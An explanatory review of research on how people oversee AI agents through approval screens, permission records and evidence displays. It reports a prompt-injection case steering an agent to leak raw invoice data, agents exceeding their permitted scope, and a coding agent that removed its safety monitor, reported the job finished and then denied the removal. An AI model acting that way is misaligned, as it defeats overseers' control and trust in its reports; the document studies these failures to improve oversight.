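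Some of that context concerns how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. When Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals, a lawyer explained that a ruling from a higher court can outweigh any number of lower ones, and an immunologist wouldn't treat a paper as established evidence before peer review. Two pieces of evidence can therefore appear in identical boxes even though they deserve very different weight. A consultant said that connecting the documents was also a way of learning what was in them, so leaving that work to a model could mean understanding less. The professionals were reacting to a guided demonstration, and the study didn't compare their judgments with and without the system.

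### Fields that look verified

A record that an agent fills in for itself, like the ticks in the web agents' specification display, only repeats the agent's account. Its contents can be false even when the field is called "evidence."

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, measured how often such fields are accurate. They trained an image question-answering agent to attach a record to every sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool call that supports the sentence, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that result. A record is valid only if the call happened, the cited evidence is genuine and the stated relation holds.

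After learning from examples, the model had a traceability accuracy of 77.5%. Further training that gave no reward for answers with any invalid record raised this to 93.6%. So developers can make the fields a model fills in itself much more reliable. But invalid records have the same tidy format as valid ones, and the benchmark didn't test whether people could tell them apart.

A valid record also doesn't guarantee a right answer. After the further training, the agent answered 78.2% of questions correctly. If the traceability figure of 93.6% also counts whole answers, at least 15% of the agent's answers had valid records but were wrong. For instance, an agent might accurately quote a sign in a photograph but draw the wrong conclusion from it. That would be a fault in the warrant, and these records have no field for the warrant.

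Numbers can make a field look even more certain. Felder and colleagues' displays showed what share of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work, such as 65.3% for one trace. People who used the blocks or the timeline could read this figure off the screen, and their median error in estimating it was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for people who read the raw text. But the figure was the share of lines that a second model had labelled as checking, and a line could be one word or a whole paragraph. A different model might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, so the decimal place reflects the precision of the arithmetic, not of the labels.

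PaperTrail's coverage bar has a similar weakness. Suppose an answer includes eight of ten relevant claims. If the model had split one of the missing claims into three, the same answer would have included eight of twelve, and its coverage would have been 67% instead of 80%. The bar also gives every claim the same weight, so an account of the backup deletion could cover nine of ten relevant facts and leave out only the manager's instruction about billing.

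The earlier separate-field record for the backups had a column showing the source of each entry. Without it, reviewers couldn't tell whether "newer copies exist for all 14 files" was the agent's claim or the result of the software counting the files. The column would help only if reviewers read it and gave the agent's entries less weight, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

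## Approval screens that also show what the agent was permitted to do

Accurate evidence can't show that anyone permitted an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with an agent whose user asks it to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a vendor's note, which cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor.

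The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A display that linked claims to evidence might make the request look safer by showing that the file came from the right invoices and that its figures matched them. A reviewer has to know what is in the file and what the user said must not be shared to spot the problem.

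Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because someone can see it only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the action itself. The proposal to delete the 14 backups was a local violation because it named the billing folder, and a reviewer only had to compare it with the manager's message. The violation would have been cumulative if the agent had first moved the billing files to a folder called "old-files" and then proposed deleting that folder.

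Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agents' records that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The vendor's note influenced this agent, but the vendor had no right to decide what the auditor received. An authority field therefore has to show who permitted the action, not just which text led to it.

### Ordinary actions that nobody allowed

Few products show reviewers anything like this. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Some prompts contain little more than "Allow this action?", and many show a raw command. None of the products lets users label data by how much the agent should trust it, so a reviewer would have no such label to warn them about the vendor's note.

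Some products use a model to decide which actions are risky enough to need a person's approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested one such check, Claude Code's auto mode, on 50 recorded sessions from six developers. The check approved 285 of the 291 actions that the researchers identified as going beyond what the developer had allowed. In one session, an agent working in project A's folder deleted a folder belonging to project B. The check approved this because deleting a local folder is an ordinary operation. The paper doesn't call this a defect, since the check tests whether an action is dangerous in itself and has no record of what the user permitted.

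The paper's own system, ConLeash, describes each action by four features and compares them with earlier permissions. An action φ falls within a permission φ′ if

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (l_i ⊑ l_i′) and (l_o ⊑ l_o′) and (τ ⊆ τ′) and (E ⊆ E′)

where l_i is the place the data comes from, l_o is the place it goes, τ is whether it is sensitive, and E is what the action does, such as reading or deleting. The symbol ⊑ means "lies within". Permission to read and write in project A's folder covers reading one file there, but not deleting that file or writing in project B's folder. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions. The comparison favours it, because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which actions went too far.

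In a separate study with 16 people, participants gave lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, which limited each permission to a stated scope. With an ordinary prompt, where "always allow" covered the whole tool, they did so in 13.3%. They were also more confident with ConLeash that they knew what they had permitted. The reported results cover people's choices and opinions, not how many excessive actions they stopped.

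An access setting is also different from permission for a task. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. An authority field that read "Access: entire workspace" would have made those changes look legitimate, while the developer's request would have shown that they weren't. In the accompanying survey of 115 software practitioners, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent can do from what the user intended.

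### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The display that Hossain and colleagues propose for the invoice case, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has four parts:

- the user's restriction, word for word;
- the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient;
- a short statement of the combined consequence, which explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor;
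- links from that statement to the recorded events behind it, with any gaps in the record shown as gaps.

The statement doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with "summary totals only".

All these facts come from an event log and from the user's own words. The software records the agent's tool calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's account of what it did. It also keeps the ancestry of every file. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to z_k, the file inherits all their ancestors:

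L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

L is the set of everything a file descends from. If the agent copies raw invoice rows into one file, copies that file into another and renames the result report.csv, L for report.csv still includes the raw invoices.

However, tracing a file's data to its source isn't enough to identify a violation. The agent has to add up the raw invoices to make even a legitimate file of totals, so the software must record what the agent did to the data as well as where it came from. Similarly, a reviewer might reject a legitimate file of totals after learning that the agent used raw invoices to make it.

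### Four displays compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display, and approved or rejected 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second display added the tool's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's restriction and a chronological log of events. The ledger contained the same facts as the third display but connected them as described above.

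The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the approval rates, with the rejection of an unsafe request as a hit.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
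| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

People approved far fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, but part of the difference came from a greater readiness to reject. If users of the conventional prompt had rejected as many legitimate requests as ledger users did, they would have approved about 43% of unsafe ones, by the d′ formula. Greater strictness would thus explain about 12 of the 31 percentage points, and higher sensitivity the other 19. This split is uncertain because the rise in d′, about 0.5, is slightly less than twice the gap that chance would typically produce with this many decisions.

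The experiment also can't show how much the authority field contributed. Unsafe approvals fell by 10.8 points between the second display and the third, but the third added both the restriction and the event log. Either could have helped, or reviewers might have needed both. Testing a display with the exact action and the restriction but no log would separate their effects. That display might be enough for reviewers to catch local violations, but in the invoice case it wouldn't show them what was in the file.

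The last two displays, the log and the ledger, allow a cleaner comparison because they contained identical facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore have reduced unsafe approvals substantially or increased them slightly. For legitimate requests, the adjusted approval rate was 1.7 points lower with the ledger, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher.

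Ledger users were about five seconds faster, which is better evidence that connecting the facts saves effort. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for log users, but that gap could be due to chance.

Their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). But the score combines people's mistakes with their correct decisions, so it can't rule out the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their redesigned trace.

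### Why 120 unsafe decisions were too few

A standard formula gives the number of decisions that an experiment needs to detect a difference between two approval rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of unsafe requests that people must judge with each display, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares they approve. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which researchers call 80% power. For approval rates of 32.5% and 24.2%,

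n = 7.84 × (0.219 + 0.183) / 0.083² ≈ 460

The experiment had 120 unsafe decisions per display. If the true rates matched the observed ones, a study of that size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

The formula also treats every decision as independent, but each volunteer judged six unsafe requests. A careless person may approve several of them, so six decisions from one person are less informative than one decision from each of six people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With six decisions each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 460 to 690 decisions, or 115 people per display instead of 20.

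A smaller benefit would be much harder to detect. If the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by about four points instead of eight, an experiment would need roughly 1,900 unsafe decisions per display even before this correction.

### When the statement is wrong or the violation is rare

The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence, but in practice software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown because its records were incomplete. If ledger users approved 24.2% of the detected violations and all the others, they would approve about 32% overall, almost the same as people using the plain log. This is the worst case, since a reviewer might notice a violation without help or be suspicious of a gap in the record. The researchers recommend an experiment with deliberately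 wrong statements to see how reviewers respond.

The software's results are also the paper's clearest evidence that the user's restriction matters. Given the restriction, the software caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate requests, a d′ of about 2.8. Without the restriction, it could warn only about actions that seemed sensitive in general, and it caught 30 of 80 violations and raised 15 false alarms, a d′ of about 0.8. People may benefit less from seeing the restriction, because they have some idea of what a user would want even when nobody tells them.

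The ledger showed no benefit when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Ledger users approved unsafe requests at about this rate overall, so these cases weren't unusually hard for them. With only 30 decisions for each display, chance could have hidden a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that one statement may compress a chain of several files too much, and propose showing the steps between the files.

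They did not preregister the analysis, and the paper doesn't state that they assigned people to displays at random. The volunteers were also enforcing a restriction someone else had set. A user who wrote "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier may remember it without help, whereas an employee reviewing requests for a whole department would depend on the screen. The authority field could therefore be more useful to the employee than to the user.

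Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most reviewers would see. If only five in 100 were unsafe and people approved requests at the same rates, the ledger would stop about 1.5 more unsafe requests than the conventional prompt, wrongly reject about 5.5 more legitimate ones and take an extra 28 minutes. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for calendar invitations. Reviewers who rarely see a violation may also read less carefully than the volunteers did, since people get used to repeated prompts.

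None of the four displays contained narrated reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a line like "I've prepared the report you asked for" would have led people to overlook the restriction, or whether the ledger would have prevented that.

### Who fills in the authority field

An authority field is of little use if the agent can fill it in. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for a tool to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. If the chatbot had filled in an authority field, it might have written "user's request". A reviewer who saw the user's actual words and chosen setting could have judged that inference.

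The agent's account can also be wrong about the action itself. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of bad actions when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card that software had built from the actual request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description, mostly because the card revealed placeholder text that the researchers had used in the test. The cards contained facts that the descriptions left out, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the source of the information. No people took part, but a human reviewer couldn't have spotted a missing fact from the description alone either.

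Every field in a separate-field record except the agent's claim therefore needs a source that the agent can't rewrite. The software can copy the restriction word for word from the user's message, since a shortened version could turn "summary totals only" into "send the auditor the report". It can take the action from the request it is about to execute and the evidence from its own log. The agent can still supply the claim, as long as the display labels it as the agent's.

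The log must also be complete and protected against changes. Wang and colleagues treat how software produces a record and how that record is protected as separate properties, and found few systems that reported tamper-evident records. Gaps cause problems even without tampering. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the event record, their software detected 63.8% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%. They had set it to block any action it couldn't assess, and the agent then completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

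The field should also list the user's refusals. Another developer in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. A list of them beside the next request would at least have let the developer compare them with the new approach.

### When the user never said

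In the invoice case the user stated a clear limit, but people often give an agent a task without mentioning everything it mustn't do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

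Participants in the group that decided on every action rejected 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 6% of the required ones, a d′ of about 1.8. But not every approval of an action beyond the tasks was clearly a mistake. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. A person supervising their own agent can grant a new permission by approving an action, as the Magentic-UI user did by adding fries to an order, but an employee who reviews requests on someone else's behalf usually can't.

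An authority field should therefore distinguish between actions the user requested, ruled out or never mentioned. For the bank transactions, it could read "Not mentioned in the task", so the reviewer would know that approving them meant granting new permission. None of these experiments tested such a label, and people may take little notice of it. In an earlier experiment, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), people who chose between their own reply and an agent's did not reliably stop private details from being shared.

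Users could also fill some of these gaps in advance. Another group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32).

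People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The experiment can't show what caused this difference because it compared whole systems, and the prompts in the group with rules covered only the kinds of action for which people had chosen "ask". Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, although the gap was just as large among people who had joined before then.

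An authority field would help a reviewer if it showed a specific limit, such as "spend up to $20 on this trip". The reviewer could then see that the $12 travel insurance the agent proposed was within the limit and that the $25 airport lounge pass was not. A rule of "ask" would add nothing useful to the field, because it gives the reviewer no limit to compare with the action.

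## Records of human approval outside the laboratory

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published the figure in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default on several subscription plans. The figure comes from people using a real product, but Anthropic doesn't state how many requests it covers or over what period.

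Careful reviewers could also produce such a high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But people may reject a sound plan because they want a different approach, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

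Many users avoid permission requests altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed almost anything. They let the agent run any program in a language such as Python for 43% of users, and any command at all for 5%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and a better approval screen can't help when users never see it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

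### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

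The table compares the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, the automated check, on the same commands. The counts of 137 and 110 follow from the published figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Each tester judged one dangerous command, so the decisions are independent, and the 95% interval for the testers' detection rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. However, the comparison doesn't include a false alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block every command, since the software company Gusto found that it blocked something in only about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

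A rough estimate for the testers assumes that they rejected 3% of harmless requests, the share of all requests that ordinary users reject. Their sensitivity (d′) would then be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about 1.5, which would make them poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve.

The 89% figure for auto mode applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In *Options, Not Clicks*, auto mode approved nearly all the actions that went beyond what developers had allowed. It does sometimes block such actions. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, auto mode stopped Claude from granting full administrative control.

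The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". But testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't state that it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. Testers also missed about 83% of the early commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

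The testers also had little to lose if something went wrong. Anthropic therefore looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the percentage for auto mode even if it prevented no harm.

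### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a 60-second browser game about approving a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev introduced the game in *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* and analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats.

The average player missed one threat in three. The post gives this as a "mean accuracy" of 66.3%, which may also include decisions about safe commands. Its miss rates for different kinds of threat are clearer:

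| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Scheduling hidden code to run later | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Opening a file of stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, they blocked 45% of requests to delete the files from a previous build, which developers do routinely. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of sessions, but they both caught every threat and blocked no more than a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8%. Without an overall false alarm rate, we can't calculate the players' sensitivity.

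The game players and the testers in Anthropic's trial worked under different conditions, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the players were better reviewers. The players had chosen a game about spotting threats, and about one in three commands they saw was a threat. The testers were working on something else when their single dangerous command appeared. The game also penalised mistakes and put players under time pressure, so its results may overstate or understate how well people review commands in ordinary work.

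#### A warning above the button

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze". In the game, that script would have sent data to an outside server. The history just above the request showed the script, under the line "I'll run the bundle analyzer — it's already set up in the project scripts."

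The players were in a similar position to a reviewer who sees narrated reasoning and evidence together. The first-person line makes the command sound routine, while the script below it shows the danger. But every player saw the same line, so we can't tell whether an impersonal version would have led to fewer approvals. Players may also have skipped the history. Either way, showing the evidence on the screen didn't prevent approvals when the request itself contained only a familiar name.

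### When bad actions are rare

Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and a careful reviewer rejects 95% of bad actions and only 2% of sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 3.7, more than twice the best result in the experiment with four approval screens. Of 100,000 actions, the reviewer rejects 95 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 4.5% of the rejections, or about one in 22, are correct. In general,

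share of rejections that are correct = wH / [wH + (1 − w)F]

where w is the share of actions that are bad, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. For half of the rejections to be correct, this reviewer could reject only about one sound action in 1,000. With the hit and false alarm rates of people who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger, only about one rejection in 188 would be correct.

A reviewer who handles 100 requests a day would see a bad one about every ten days, and would wrongly reject about 20 sound ones in between. Those mistakes interrupt work and may teach the reviewer to be less suspicious. This needn't be irrational. Signal detection theory gives a rule for when to reject an action:

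LR > [(1 − w) / w] × (C_R / C_A)

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often a bad action would give the reviewer this impression than a sound one would. C_R is the harm from rejecting a sound action, and C_A is the harm from approving a bad one. If the two harms are equal, a game player should reject a command when LR is above about 2, but a reviewer who sees one bad action in 1,000 should reject only when LR is above 999. If approving a bad action does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the reviewer's threshold falls to about 10.

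Under the earlier rule (pL > k), a ten-second check is worth making at these odds only if a bad action would take more than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes, to repair. Recovering from the loss of a company's database would easily take longer than that, but undoing an unwanted change to a draft probably wouldn't. A reviewer who gives both requests the same quick glance is therefore checking at least one of them badly.

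### False accounts and apologies

Sometimes an agent's account of its own conduct is false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its coding agents had removed a safety monitor while moving a program to match some reference code. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent first told the user it had finished the job, without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked about the monitor directly, the agent denied removing it.

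Another agent had told the agent never to disable the monitor, but the agent used weaker words when it passed this instruction on to a subagent. A reviewer who saw only the weaker version could have thought that it permitted the removal.

Someone could show that the denial was false by comparing the program before and after the change, but finding out why the agent denied it is much harder. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. A reviewer can't tell from the words "I didn't remove it" whether the agent was trying to deceive or had produced a plausible answer without checking the program.

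An agent's account can also take the form of a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it replied with the words in the headline and added, "I guessed instead of verifying."

Parts of this confession are easy to check. A log can show whether the agent checked the storage's contents before deleting it, and the instructions can show whether anyone asked for the deletion. But the confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent wrote it after an upset user had asked what happened, and a model may produce an apology because one fits the conversation.

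The confession also leaves out causes that the company could fix. Crane reported that the agent had found an access key in an unrelated file, that the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the deletion without confirmation, and that the backups were close enough to the database for the same command to erase them. Railway later restored the data. A reader who relied on the confession alone might try to make the agent more careful but leave the key where it was. In a later case, an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as blaming "my own carelessness".

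One such case proves that agents' accounts of their actions aren't always accurate. These cases can't show how often the accounts are wrong, because journalists rarely write about accurate ones. They also don't show that a humanlike voice misled anyone. The first-person denial would have been just as false if it had been worded "Monitor not removed", and nobody at PocketOS had a chance to approve the deletion.

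### What a better display could recover

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is accurate, safe and permitted. The agent produces plans, reasoning text and tool calls faster than the user can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and adds that the workload grows with the number of agents.

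The argument also concerns skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which people get less practice as machines take over more work, but still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. A programmer who stops writing code may eventually struggle to recognise a bad change. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train agents to win approval, tired reviewers could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agents would then produce more of them.

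The evidence for workload is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' reports that they feel distant from code they have to review, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people who approve agents' actions become less able to spot bad ones over months or years. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial happened within single sessions, which are too short for people to forget what a destructive command looks like.

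Mitchell and colleagues think better displays are necessary but not sufficient, because a reviewer still needs attention and expertise to use them. Results from the game give a rough estimate of how much a display might help. Players missed 52.5% of the three threats hidden behind familiar script names, but only 28.4% of other attacks of the same general kind. If showing the script in the request lowered the first rate to the second, it would prevent about 46% of those misses. In Anthropic's trial, the request already contained the dangerous command, so more facts might not have much helped testers who weren't reading it.

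Reviewers might pay more attention if they saw fewer requests. If an automated check screened the same 100,000 actions, 100 of them bad, and flagged 89% of the bad ones and 1% of the sound ones, a person would review 1,088 requests, about 8% of them bad. That is about 80 times the original rate, so each request would justify up to 80 times as much review time. But the other 11 bad actions would go ahead unseen, along with any unauthorised ones that the check mistook for ordinary work. Reviewers would also see fewer routine actions, which could make Bainbridge's problem worse.

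Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend changing the job as well as the screen, with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If a company planted one harmless fake in every 50 requests, its reviewers would see about 20 times as many bad requests as they would at a natural rate of one in 1,000. The company would also learn what share of bad requests its reviewers catch, which ordinary approval records don't show. But managers could use the results to punish employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.
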